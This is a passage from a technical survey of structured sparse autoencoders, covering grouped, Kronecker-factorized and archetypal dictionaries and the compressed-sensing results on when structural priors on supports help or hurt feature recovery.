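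Suppose groups have four dimensions and the data contain French, contracts and months, with the months in a plane perpendicular to $u$ and $v$. A French contract dated in May needs three active groups if each concept has its own group. If all three concepts share a group, it needs only one, and the reconstruction is still exact for every combination. A flat dictionary can't reduce the number of active latents by merging concepts this way, but it can represent May with a single latent instead of the two otherwise needed for a month. On the same data, sparsity therefore favours merging concepts in the grouped dictionary and splitting the months into separate latents in the flat one. SASA's rank penalty doesn't prevent merging, because perpendicular directions add the same amount to the penalty whether they are in one group or several.

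Concepts do merge in practice. One SASA group on GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions inside it. Those concepts are at least related, but merged concepts can also be unrelated. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used artificial data with 128 known concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, and found up to three unrelated lines in one three-dimensional block.

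They tried to prevent this by mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of their selection rules worked. Larger blocks tend to have longer score vectors, so the rules selected them too often. Rules that corrected for size selected one-dimensional blocks too often instead. A different assignment of concepts to blocks would have given a lower loss, but training couldn't reach it because moving a concept out of the block that learned it first temporarily raises the loss.

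Grouping doesn't eliminate splitting either. In the same data, some curved concepts occupied two blocks, which held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. Which concepts split varied between training runs, and every concept occupied a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the architecture didn't force the splits. The blocks still recovered concepts better than flat latents sorted into groups after training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the blocks scored 0.77 and the sorted latents 0.65 at best. When the concepts were correlated, the blocks stayed at 0.77 while the sorted latents fell to 0.59, because co-activation no longer reliably showed which latents belonged together.

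To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram added a rule that goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with those of a block already chosen. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. The rule prevents overlapping blocks from being active together, which brings back a little of the exclusion found in Switch SAEs. If two different concepts have overlapping directions, the rule could omit one of them.

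Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, instead used labelled objects in photographs to decide what each group should contain. They had a language model judge whether a group's strongest responses shared a specific meaning. Groups that started from the labelled objects passed 93% of these checks, compared with 68% for groups that used the labels only during training. The dictionaries had just 75 groups for everything in the photographs, so many concepts were likely to be merged. Labels are of limited use for finding concepts that nobody has thought of, although the guided groups were somewhat better at detecting kinds of objects left out of the guidance.

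### Grouping samples instead of latents

A group penalty can also link two inputs instead of two latents. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar vectors. Flat SAEs trained on those vectors tend to learn latents that respond only to images or only to text, so a picture of a dog and the word "dog" may share no active latents.

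Kaushik and colleagues trained an SAE on matching pairs and added the group penalty familiar from regression, with one group for each latent's two strengths:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2},$$

where $z$ is the code of the image and $w$ that of the caption. If the two codes use different latents at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they use the same latent, it is about 1.41. This is a soft constraint that favours a shared support, and each latent keeps its own reading. Together with a form of random masking during training, it produced more latents that respond to both images and text, and fewer dead ones. The same method worked for CLAP, a similar model for sound and text.

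Kaushik and colleagues also prove that any dictionary split between images and text can be turned into one where matching codes overlap. But the construction may add one atom for every pair in the data, so it doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists. The penalty may be unhelpful for concepts that belong to only one medium, such as the graininess of a photograph that no caption mentions. The dictionary can still have a latent for graininess, but its penalty isn't reduced, as it would be for a latent that mixes graininess with something from the caption.

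## Factorized atoms: when the directions themselves are constrained

Expert routing and groups restrict which latents can be active together, but leave each atom free to point in any direction. Other dictionaries do the reverse. They let any $K$ latents be active together and restrict the atoms, as Mendoza-Smith did by making most of each atom's numbers zero. In a separable dictionary, each atom is the product of two shorter vectors. (KronSAE isn't one of these, because it factorizes only the encoder and learns a free atom for every latent.)

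### What a separable atom can't represent

An atom's 4,096 numbers fit in a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The atom is separable, written $a \otimes b$, if the number in row $i$ and column $j$ is always $a_i b_j$ for some vectors $a$ and $b$ of 64 numbers each. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ gives the same atom, so a separable atom has $64 + 64 - 1 = 127$ free numbers instead of 4,096.

In four dimensions, $(3, 1, 6, 2)$ is separable because its table has the rows $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$, and the second is twice the first. But $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ isn't separable. If two opposite corners of a separable table are non-zero, the other two must be non-zero as well, and here they are zero. This is the crossing rule, applied to the positions inside an atom instead of to the latents.

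Most directions are far from separable. The largest cosine between a direction and any separable atom is the largest singular value of the direction's table. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, this is about $2/\sqrt{64} = 0.25$, so the best separable atom accounts for about 6% of the squared length. It takes about 12 atoms to account for half, and 64 to reconstruct the direction exactly.

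A Kronecker dictionary $D = A \otimes B$ also shares the short vectors between atoms, because it pairs every column of a small dictionary $A$ with every column of another, $B$. If $A$ and $B$ each have 256 columns of 64 numbers, $D$ has 65,536 atoms built from 32,768 learned numbers, whereas an unconstrained decoder of the same shape has 268 million.

Requiring atoms to be separable can prevent some fusion. Suppose the French direction is $u = a_1 \otimes b_1$ and the contract direction is $v = a_2 \otimes b_2$, with $a_1$ perpendicular to $a_2$ and $b_1$ to $b_2$. The dictionary can represent a French contract, $3u + 2v$, with two active latents, but no separable atom points in that direction. The closest is $u$ itself, with a cosine of 0.83. The combined atom $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ that causes absorption is impossible for the same reason. If $u$ and $v$ share a short vector, their sum is separable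 and absorption is possible again. But adding that sum to the dictionary requires a new column in one factor, which also creates an unwanted atom for each of the remaining columns in the other factor. Whether this reduces absorption in practice seems to be untested.

### One weak factor weakens the whole dictionary

Anyone interpreting a sparse code hopes that no other sparse code explains the activation equally well. Compressed sensing has several tests for this kind of uniqueness, and Jokar and Mehrmann (2009), in *Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems*, worked out how a Kronecker dictionary performs on them.

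Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms of a dictionary. The cosine between two separable atoms is the product of the cosines between their parts:

$$\langle a_i \otimes b_j,\; a_k \otimes b_l \rangle = \langle a_i, a_k \rangle \, \langle b_j, b_l \rangle.$$

If two atoms share the part from $A$, the first factor on the right is 1, and the atoms overlap exactly as much as their parts from $B$ do. If they share neither part, the product is no larger than either cosine. The dictionary's coherence is therefore the larger of the two factors' coherences, so low coherence in $A$ can't compensate for high coherence in $B$.

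Even two excellent factors fall well short of an excellent free dictionary. A dictionary of $n$ atoms in $m$ dimensions has a coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The minimum coherence $\mu$ is 0.015 for 65,536 free atoms in 4,096 dimensions, but 0.108 for 256 atoms in 64 dimensions. Minimising the L1 penalty is guaranteed to find the sparsest code if that code has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active latents. At these minimum values, the guarantee holds for up to 33 active latents in the free dictionary but only five in the Kronecker one.

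Trained dictionaries, however, have coherence far above the minimum. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a coherence of 0.728 for a flat TopK SAE on the image model DINOv2, and at that value the guarantee covers only a single active latent. Flat SAEs therefore don't have the guarantee in practice, so switching to a Kronecker decoder would not lose it. Coherence can still matter when it is high across the whole dictionary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes artificial data whose true atoms all shared a large common component. Standard training on that data left over 95% of a dictionary unused.

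Spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. As the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, a code with fewer active latents than half the spark is always the unique sparsest one. Jokar and Mehrmann prove that if both factors have more atoms than dimensions, the spark of the Kronecker dictionary is the smaller of the factors' sparks. *How Long to Estimate Sparse MIMO Channels* (2021), on wireless communication, separately proves that the dictionary's spark can't be lower than that.

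It can't be higher because every dependence in one factor reappears throughout the dictionary. If $b_3 = 0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, then for every column $a$ of the other factor,

$$a \otimes b_3 = 0.6\,(a \otimes b_1) + 0.8\,(a \otimes b_2).$$

One active latent then gives the same activation as two active latents, and this ambiguity occurs once for each of the 256 columns in $A$.

Any 65 vectors in 64 dimensions are dependent, so the spark of the 64-by-64 example is at most 65, and a code is guaranteed to be unique only if it has at most 32 active latents. A free dictionary in 4,096 dimensions can have a spark of 4,097, which would raise this limit to 2,048. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* use $K$ of 50 or 100, which would exceed the Kronecker limit but not the free one. These limits describe the worst case, though. When both factors have a spark of 65, each of the smallest dependent sets lies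 in a single row or column of the grid of atoms, so a code whose 50 latents are spread over many rows may still be unique.

Jokar and Mehrmann also study a stricter measure, the restricted isometry constant, which shows how far any $k$ atoms are from behaving like perpendicular ones. A Kronecker dictionary's constant is at least as large as the larger of its factors' constants, and sometimes larger. In one example with $k = 3$, the factors had constants of 1 and 0.71, and their Kronecker product had a constant of 1.05.

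### Less data, under strong assumptions

A Kronecker dictionary has far fewer numbers to learn, so it should need less data. If its factors have $m_1$ and $m_2$ dimensions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ atoms, the full dictionary has $m = m_1 m_2$ dimensions and $p = p_1 p_2$ atoms. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Kronecker-Structured Dictionary Learning* (Shakeri, Bajwa and Sarwate, 2016) derives a lower bound on the error of any learning method, which implies that the number of samples needed scales with $m_1 p_1 + m_2 p_2$ instead of $mp$. In the 64-by-64 example, $m_1 p_1 + m_2 p_2$ is 8,192 times smaller than $mp$.

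How many samples are enough is a separate matter. Shakeri, Sarwate and Bajwa (2017), in *Identifiability of Kronecker-structured Dictionaries for Tensor Data*, prove that the following number suffices to recover each factor $k$ to within an error $\varepsilon_k$:

$$\max_k \; O\!\left(m_k\, p_k^3\, \varepsilon_k^{-2}\right), \qquad \text{compared with} \quad O\!\left(m\, p^3\, \varepsilon^{-2}\right) \text{ for a free dictionary.}$$

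Without their constants and error terms, the formulas give about $10^9$ samples for the Kronecker dictionary in the example and $10^{18}$ for the free one. Researchers train useful flat SAEs on fewer than $10^9$ tokens, so the formulas are better for comparing designs than for predicting how much data an SAE needs.

The proof assumes that a Kronecker dictionary generated the data. It shows only that the loss has a local minimum near the true factors, which training from a random start might never reach. Its most restrictive assumption is that the supports form full rectangles in the grid of atoms, like the active experts in each head of Monet. The dictionary itself doesn't require this.

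Ghassemi, Shakeri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Separable Dictionaries for Tensor Data*, drop the assumption about rectangles and loosen the atoms as well. Their dictionary is a sum of $r$ Kronecker products:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{r} A_t \otimes B_t.$$

Each atom is then a sum of up to $r$ separable pieces. With $r = 2$, the forbidden atom $(1,0,0,1)$ becomes possible, as $(1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1)$. The sufficient number of samples and the number of learned values both grow in proportion to $r$. In the 64-by-64 example, $r = 4$ needs 131,072 values, still about 2,000 times fewer than a free decoder. But four separable pieces account for only about a fifth of a random direction, and removing every restriction on the dictionary could take 16,384 terms. A small $r$ therefore helps only if the true atoms are close to separable.

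### Images have axes

Rows and columns are meaningful in an image because neighbouring pixels within them tend to be related, so separable atoms are a sensible starting point. Ghassemi and colleagues learned dictionaries for a well-known test photograph. With $r = 1$, the atoms were mostly horizontal and vertical patterns, which reconstruct diagonal edges poorly. Atoms with clear diagonals appeared as $r$ increased.

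Factorizing reduces the number of parameters most when the data has several such axes. Shakeri and colleagues give the example of images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 32 wavelengths. A free dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions would have about $10^{15}$ parameters, while three factors, one per axis, would have about two million in total.

*Tensor-SAE* (Shastry, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a sparse autoencoder for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each atom is the product of a colour mix, a vertical profile and a horizontal profile. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, such an atom has 65 free numbers instead of 3,072, and its colour mix is the same everywhere, up to strength and sign. A linear rule predicted the effect of editing a latent with an $R^2$ of about 0.93, which makes colour edits controllable. For its number of parameters and operations, Tensor-SAE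 also reconstructed images better than a dense SAE and a convolutional autoencoder, but it lost some pixel-level accuracy. These results are about pictures and don't show that separable atoms would find the concepts inside an image model, whose activations needn't keep colour, height and width separate.

### Language models have no obvious axes

The 4,096 numbers in a language model's activation could be arranged in a 64-by-64 table, but their order would be arbitrary. In the four-dimensional example, $(1,1,0,0)$ is separable, but swapping its second and fourth numbers gives $(1,0,0,1)$, which isn't. Reordering the activation's coordinates this way, and the model's weights to match, doesn't change anything the model computes. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes the more general point that the residual stream's coordinate system is arbitrary. A separable dictionary trained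 on raw activations would therefore favour some concepts over others because of how the model happens to store its numbers.

One remedy is to learn a suitable coordinate system. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine fillers, such as "actor", with roles, such as subject or object. They approximate an activation as

$$W \,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

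where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are learned vectors for a filler and its role, vec writes the table as one long vector, and $W$ is a learned linear map. The sentences all followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in models made for embedding text and over 60% in ordinary language models.

A good fit doesn't by itself show that the model has such axes. In some of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the filler vectors had 128 dimensions, more than the 82 words in the pattern. The words can then all have linearly independent vectors, so $W$ can send each filler-role pair to any direction, just as a free dictionary would. Better evidence comes from a test in which they left some pairs out of training and the approximation still worked for them. But they supplied the roles by hand and used a single sentence pattern,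 so their method is still far from a dictionary that discovers unknown concepts in ordinary text.

A model's layers provide a ready-made axis for factorizing atoms. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reads several layers at once and gives each latent one atom per layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that a standard crosscoder's latents depended on only about two of eight layers on average. They replaced its separate weights for each layer with a low-rank factorization shared across latents and layers, keeping the number of parameters the same. On Gemma 2 2B, explained variance rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and the average F1 at detecting known categories of text rose from 51% to 82%. SAEs trained on single layers reached an explained variance of 0.87 and an F1 of 65%.

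Factorization alone didn't make the latents depend on more layers. On Pythia-410M, they did so only when Demou and colleagues also hid random layers during training, which roughly doubled the effective number of layers per latent. The results come from one run per model on eight middle layers, and they don't show that the directions within a layer can be factorized.

A second pair of axes comes from taking the outer product of the activation $x$ with itself. The bilinear autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) decompose the matrix $xx^\top$ into a sparse sum of matrices $ww^\top$. Rotating the activations only rotates each $w$, so this kind of separability doesn't depend on the basis used to represent the activations.

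### Atoms made from data

Archetypal SAEs (Fel, Lubana and colleagues) restrict atoms without needing axes. Each atom must lie in the convex hull of the data, which means it is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In practice, the averages use 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations, and a relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull. The aim is stability, because flat SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn noticeably different atoms.

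The hull can exclude a concept's own direction. Suppose every text is a contract or recipe in French or English, with the language at strength 3 and the type of text at strength 2. In any average of these texts, the language strengths add up to 3, so no atom can represent "contract" alone. The closest is the average of the French and English contracts, $1.5u + 1.5e + 2v$, where $u$, $e$ and $v$ are the French, English and contract directions. Its cosine with $v$ is only 0.69. The fused atom for French contracts is allowed, however, because $3u + 2v$ is a data point. With ten equally common languages instead of two, the cosine rises to 0.90 because the languages partly average out. Concepts that occur in only one context are therefore the hardest to isolate.

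The relaxed archetypal SAE explained 89.3% of the variance on DINOv2, compared with 89.5% for a flat TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues then matched the atoms of different runs as well as possible and measured the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, which was 0.93 for the archetypal SAE and 0.54 for the flat one.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from the starting point. The archetypal runs all began with the same cluster centres as atoms, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They tested this on DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits and on one layer of Pythia-160m. The distances below are averages of 1 minus the cosine between matched atoms, so lower means more stable:

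| Dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | $R^2$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Flat, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When the dictionaries shared a starting point, removing the hull made them more stable and improved reconstruction. In a longer experiment on Pythia, both designs began from random atoms. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest atom in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for flat ones, so the hull slowed convergence. Brzozowski and Chung didn't try other training settings, but the shared-start comparison is strong evidence against the original explanation.

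Their criticism doesn't cover the other benefits Fel and colleagues report. In one benchmark, SAEs had to find a separate latent for each object in collages of four objects. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs reached an accuracy of about 0.95, compared with 0.81 for TopK. The cluster centres may have helped here too, and the comparison can't rule this out because it has no flat SAE that starts from them. But clustering alone scored only 0.77, so the centres are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

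The archetypal atoms also overlap far more, with a coherence of 0.973. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for them and 142 for the flat SAE's atoms. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by their squared length along the direction they share most. That direction therefore accounts for about 17% of the total squared length in the archetypal dictionary and 0.7% in the flat one. Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of organisation, while *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) treats a high one as better because it suggests more diverse concepts. Averaging real activations tends to create shared components, as in the contract example, so the low rank may come from the constraint rather than from how DINOv2 organises its concepts.

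## When a structural prior helps and when it hurts: results from compressed sensing

Each constraint described so far removes codes that a flat dictionary would allow. This can help by leaving fewer wrong codes to confuse with the right one. In the toy dictionary from the start, the fourth atom is a mixture of two others, $a_4 = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_3$. The activation $(1.8, 0, 1.6)$ therefore equals both $0.6\,a_1 + 2\,a_4$ and $1.8\,a_1 + 1.6\,a_3$. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so reconstruction error can't show which is correct. If a structure forbids latents 1 and 3 from being active together, only the first code remains. That code is correct if concepts 1 and 4 produced the activation, but wrong if concepts 1 and 3 did.

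Researchers in compressed sensing and statistics have worked out how much a structural prior helps when it is correct, and how wrong it can be before it does harm.

### Why the number of supports matters

Recovery requires different sparse codes to produce clearly different activations, and the usual condition for this is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary $D$ has this property for $K$ active latents if, for some constant $\delta$ below 1,

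$$(1-\delta)\,\|f\|^2 \le \|Df\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|f\|^2$$

for every code $f$ with at most $K$ non-zero entries. In plain words, the dictionary barely changes the length of sparse codes. Two codes with $K$ active latents each differ in at most $2K$ places, so if the property holds for $2K$, they can't produce the same activation. The toy dictionary doesn't have it, because the difference between its two codes isn't zero but produces an activation of zero.

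With a structure, the property only has to hold for the codes that the structure allows, and for sums of a few of them. Baraniuk and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on how many measurements $M$ are enough for the allowed codes when the atoms are random:

$$M \ge \frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\left(\ln(2m_K) + K \ln\frac{12}{\delta} + t\right).$$

Here $m_K$ is the number of allowed supports, $c$ is a fixed constant, and the chance of failure is at most $e^{-t}$. The logarithm appears because the chance that random atoms fail on one support shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows. With $m_K$ supports, the chance that they fail on at least one is at most $m_K$ times as large, and an increase in $M$ proportional to $\ln m_K$ offsets this.

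The base-2 logarithm of $m_K$ is the number of bits needed to say which support is active. A flat dictionary with 16,384 latents and 32 active ones has $\binom{16384}{32}$ supports, and naming one takes about 330 bits. If the same latents form 4,096 blocks of four and eight blocks are active, there are still 32 active latents, but naming the support takes only $\log_2 \binom{4096}{8} \approx 81$ bits. The same calculation works for other designs:

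| 16,384 latents, 32 active | Bits to name the support |
|---|---|
| Flat | 330 |
| 1,024 Kronecker heads of 4 by 4 | 330 (saves less than half a bit) |
| Eight experts, one active | 237 |
| Blocks of four, eight active | 81 |
| One binary tree | at most 56 |

The experts save three bits for each latent after the first, because all latents in a set must belong to the same one of eight experts. The Kronecker heads save almost nothing. A random set of 32 latents contains 496 pairs, and each pair has about a 0.05% chance of being one that the crossing rule restricts, so at least 73% of all sets contain no restricted pair. KronSAE's rule is therefore hardly a prior on supports, although it also ties together the strengths of latents in the same head. The rule is unlikely to explain KronSAE's better interpretability scores.

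Reducing the bits by a factor of four reduces the measurements by less than that, because the term $K \ln(12/\delta)$ stays the same. That term covers the strengths of the active latents, which must be recovered from the measurements even when the support is known. At $\delta = 0.1$, and leaving out $t$, the sum in brackets is 383 for the flat dictionary and 210 for the blocks, so the blocks need about 45% fewer measurements. If the support were known, the sum would still be 154.

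### Trees and blocks

Requiring the active coefficients to form a rooted tree lowers the number of measurements needed from order $K \log(N/K)$ to order $K$, where $K$ is the number of active coefficients and $N$ is the number of possible ones. Each active coefficient after the root must be the child of another active coefficient, so there are few positions for the next one, however large the tree is. If the active coefficients instead form $K$ blocks of $J$ coefficients each, out of $N$ possible blocks, the order falls from $JK \log(N/K)$ to $JK + K\log(N/K)$.

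Baraniuk and colleagues tested the tree on a piecewise smooth signal of 1,024 numbers, using only 80 random measurements. They modified a standard recovery algorithm to keep the best tree-shaped support at each step instead of the largest coefficients. With $K = 26$, the normalised error was 0.037, compared with 0.036 for the best approximation by a tree of that size. The 80 measurements were too few for standard methods. A second algorithm had an error of 0.627 on this signal without the tree and 0.080 with it.

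The tree-based method recovered 500 random signals made of cubic curves with jumps nearly perfectly from $3K$ measurements, while the standard method needed $5K$. Each time the signal's length doubled, the standard method needed about $K$ more measurements and the tree-based method needed no more. The block-based method did similarly well. In an example with six active blocks of 64 coefficients, it recovered the signal, whereas the standard method shrank the true coefficients and added false ones.

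Structures can also be combined. Chen, Li and Huang (2013), in *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing*, studied data with several channels, such as the colours of a photograph, where every channel has the same tree-shaped support. The third column of this table evaluates their formulas, without the unknown constants, for $T = 3$ channels, $N = 16{,}384$ and $k = 32$:

| Structure used | Order of measurements | Value |
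|---|---|---|
| None | $Tk + Tk\log(N/k)$ | 695 |
| Shared support | $Tk + k\log(N/k)$ | 296 |
| Tree in each channel | $Tk + T\log(N/k)$ | 115 |
| Both | $Tk + \log(N/k)$ | 102 |

Adding the shared support helps a great deal without a tree but only slightly with one, because the tree has already removed most of the uncertainty about the support, and the 96 strengths must still be measured in every case.

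The tree result depends on having a single root, so it transfers poorly to existing tree-structured SAEs. The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues has 16,384 roots. Specifying 32 active parents and one of 16 sub-latents for each takes $330 + 32 \times 4 = 458$ bits, compared with 862 for a flat dictionary with the same total number of latents, 64 of them active. The saving is large, but 330 of the 458 bits are used to specify the parents, and that number still grows with the size of the dictionary.

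### How wrong a structure can be

All these gains assume that the structure is correct. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, calculated exactly when a particular structure stops helping. They considered two regression problems with the same list of possible variables. Each has $s$ variables with non-zero weights, and a fraction $a$ of these are common to both problems. The Lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, can solve each problem separately. The alternative solves both together and penalises the larger of the two weights on each variable:

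$$\sum_j \max\left(|w_j|, |w'_j|\right).$$

If a variable has a weight of 3 in one problem, it can have any weight up to 3 in the other without increasing the penalty. This helps when the variable belongs in both problems. When it belongs in only one, the penalty no longer keeps it from fitting noise in the other.

For random measurements, the joint method needs $(4 - 3a)/2$ times as many samples as the Lasso to find both supports, where $a$ is the fraction of each support that is shared. It therefore helps only if $a$ is more than two thirds. Simulations with 128 to 512 variables closely matched this prediction.

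The formula also requires the shared variables to have nearly equal weights in the two problems. If all of them differ by more than the strength of the penalty, the ratio rises to at least $(4 - 2a)/2$, and the joint method never helps:

| Overlap $a$ | Samples relative to the Lasso, equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | at least 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | at least 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | at least 2 |

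So a structure can correctly specify which variables matter and still bring no benefit, because its assumptions about their sizes are wrong. The two-thirds threshold is specific to this penalty. Kaushik and colleagues' penalty for matching images with captions has the same purpose but uses the Euclidean length of the two strengths instead of their maximum, so its threshold may differ.

*Recovering Compressively Sampled Signals Using Partial Support Information* (Friedlander, Mansour and colleagues, 2010) studies a different kind of prior, a guess about which coefficients are non-zero. In a video, this guess could come from the previous frame. The recovery method multiplies the L1 penalty on the guessed coefficients by a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. For any weight below 1, the recovery guarantee improves only if more than half of the guessed coefficients are actually non-zero.

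The threshold follows from counting mistakes. If 100 coefficients are non-zero, making no guess leaves 100 omissions. Each correct entry in a guess removes an omission and each wrong entry adds a mistake, so a guess reduces the total only if more than half its entries are correct. A guess of 100 coefficients makes 60 mistakes if 70 are correct (30 omissions and 30 wrong entries) and 140 if only 30 are correct.

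In one version of the guarantee, the isometry constant for four times the number of non-zero coefficients must be below

$$\frac{3 - q^2}{3 + q^2}, \qquad q = \omega + (1-\omega)\sqrt{r},$$

where $r$ is the number of mistakes divided by the number of non-zero coefficients. Without a guess, $q = 1$ and the limit is 0.5. A higher limit is better because more dictionaries satisfy it. With $\omega = 0.2$, the limit is 0.63 for the guess that is 70% correct and 0.39 for the one that is 30% correct. Removing the penalty on the guessed coefficients altogether gives 0.67 and 0.36. Trusting the guess completely therefore gains a little when it is good and loses a little more when it is bad. These are conditions that guarantee success, so a method can do better than they predict.

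### Groups that fit and groups that don't

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, studied the group penalty described earlier, for groups that don't overlap. Suppose that $s$ of $p$ weights are non-zero, and that covering them takes $g$ of $m$ groups, which contain $k$ weights in total. Leaving out constants and the chance of failure, the squared error of the group method after $n$ samples is at most of order

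$$\frac{k + g \ln m}{n}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{s \ln p}{n} \text{ for the Lasso.}$$

The group method has to find only $g$ groups instead of $s$ separate weights, but it has to estimate every weight in those groups, including the $k - s$ that are zero. Huang and Zhang say that no small change to the method fixes this.

The experiments for both cases used 512 weights, 64 of them non-zero, and 192 samples. With groups of four that matched the non-zero weights exactly, the relative error was 0.042 for the group method and 0.344 for the Lasso. With groups of 16 that were only a quarter full, the errors were 0.669 and 0.362. The bounds show the direction of the effect but not where it reverses. Without constants, they give 311 for the group method and 399 for the Lasso in the second case, which wrongly favours the group method.

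A one-dimensional concept that doesn't share its SASA group with others fills only a sixth of it, which is a smaller share than in the groups that failed in this experiment. This fits SASA's results on first letters, where groups of two had less absorption than groups of six.

Unequal group sizes also bias the method towards large groups, because the penalty per weight is smaller in them. When all the non-zero weights were in groups of one, the group method did worse than the Lasso. Jerpelea and Ananthram found a similar bias when they mixed blocks of different sizes in a sparse dictionary.

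### Charging for a support instead of forbidding it

Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, treat all these structures as special cases of a price list. Each support $F$ has a price $\text{cl}(F)$ in bits, and the prices must satisfy

$$\sum_F 2^{-\text{cl}(F)} \le 1.$$

This is the condition for a code in which every support has its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. Not every support can have a short code, so shortening some codes means lengthening others. The complexity of a support is its code length plus its number of active coefficients, and the number of random measurements needed is proportional to this sum. Giving a support a code length of $b$ bits is equivalent to assuming that it has a probability of about $2^{-b}$. Forbidding a support means giving it an infinite code length, or a probability of zero.

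Forbidding supports saves very few bits compared with giving them longer codes. In the dictionary with blocks of four, encoding an allowed support takes 81 bits, and no other support can be encoded. Suppose each code instead begins with an extra bit that indicates whether the support consists of whole blocks. Supports made of whole blocks then take 82 bits, and every other support with 32 active latents takes 331, one more than in a flat dictionary. The prior therefore does almost no harm when it is wrong, while keeping nearly all of its advantage when it is right.

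Small exceptions can take far fewer than 331 bits to encode. Huang and colleagues describe codes that combine whole groups with single coefficients. In such a code, one extra latent outside the active blocks adds about 16 bits: 14 for its number, one to mark it as single and one to mark that the list continues. If French contracts broke the block structure by a single latent, the code could represent them with those extra bits.

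Hard constraints in SAEs therefore need another justification, mainly that they save computation. A Switch SAE, for example, can't allow an exception for a latent whose score it hasn't computed. Finding the support that takes the fewest bits to encode is also hard in general. Huang and colleagues approximate it with a greedy search that repeatedly adds the block that removes the most error per extra bit. Like matching pursuit, this takes many steps for every activation. KronSAE and gated trees with full encoders already compute all their scores, so they could more easily use a soft version of their rules.

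### When SAEs recover the true features

In these theorems, structure reduces the number of measurements needed. For an SAE, the number of measurements is the dimension of the activation, which may already be large enough without structure. In experiments on artificial data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that a method that solves for each code separately becomes nearly perfect at about $2K \ln(F/K)$ measurements. For a dictionary like those in *Qwen-Scope*, with 65,536 latents and $K = 50$, that is about 720, well below the activations' 4,096 dimensions. A dictionary for GPT-2 with 24,576 latents and 120 active ones, as in the SASA comparison, would need about 1,280, but GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions. By this estimate, structure could make recovery possible on GPT-2 but isn't needed for recovery on the larger model. Both estimates of the measurements needed are probably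 too low, because the atoms of a trained SAE are less favourable than random ones.

The same experiments suggest that a shortage of measurements isn't what limits SAEs. SAEs scored between 0.2 and 0.5 however many measurements they had, where 1 means the recovered latents match the true ones perfectly. A structure that only reduces the number of measurements needed therefore wouldn't fix the poor recovery, but one that changes which atoms the SAE learns might. The theorems about fixed dictionaries don't cover that effect.

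The analogy is also weaker because the encoder makes only a single pass. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) compares ways of reading features from an activation. A single linear map that reads every combination of $k$ active features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as $k^2$, while a method that searches for the sparsest code needs only about $k \log(F/k)$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a linear map would need 10,000 dimensions for 100 active features. An SAE encoder is somewhat more powerful because it adds a nonlinearity after the linear map. When two rarely active features share one dimension, a ReLU can read both almost perfectly, while a linear map leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The survey gives no general bound for such encoders, because the number of dimensions they need depends on the nonlinearity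 and the data.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs directly in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that features occur independently, that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, and that the encoder and decoder have the same weights. Under these assumptions, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the resulting code can be wrong. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE's code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, so the second feature, though the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. In another example, three features at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first appears in the code, at 0.3.

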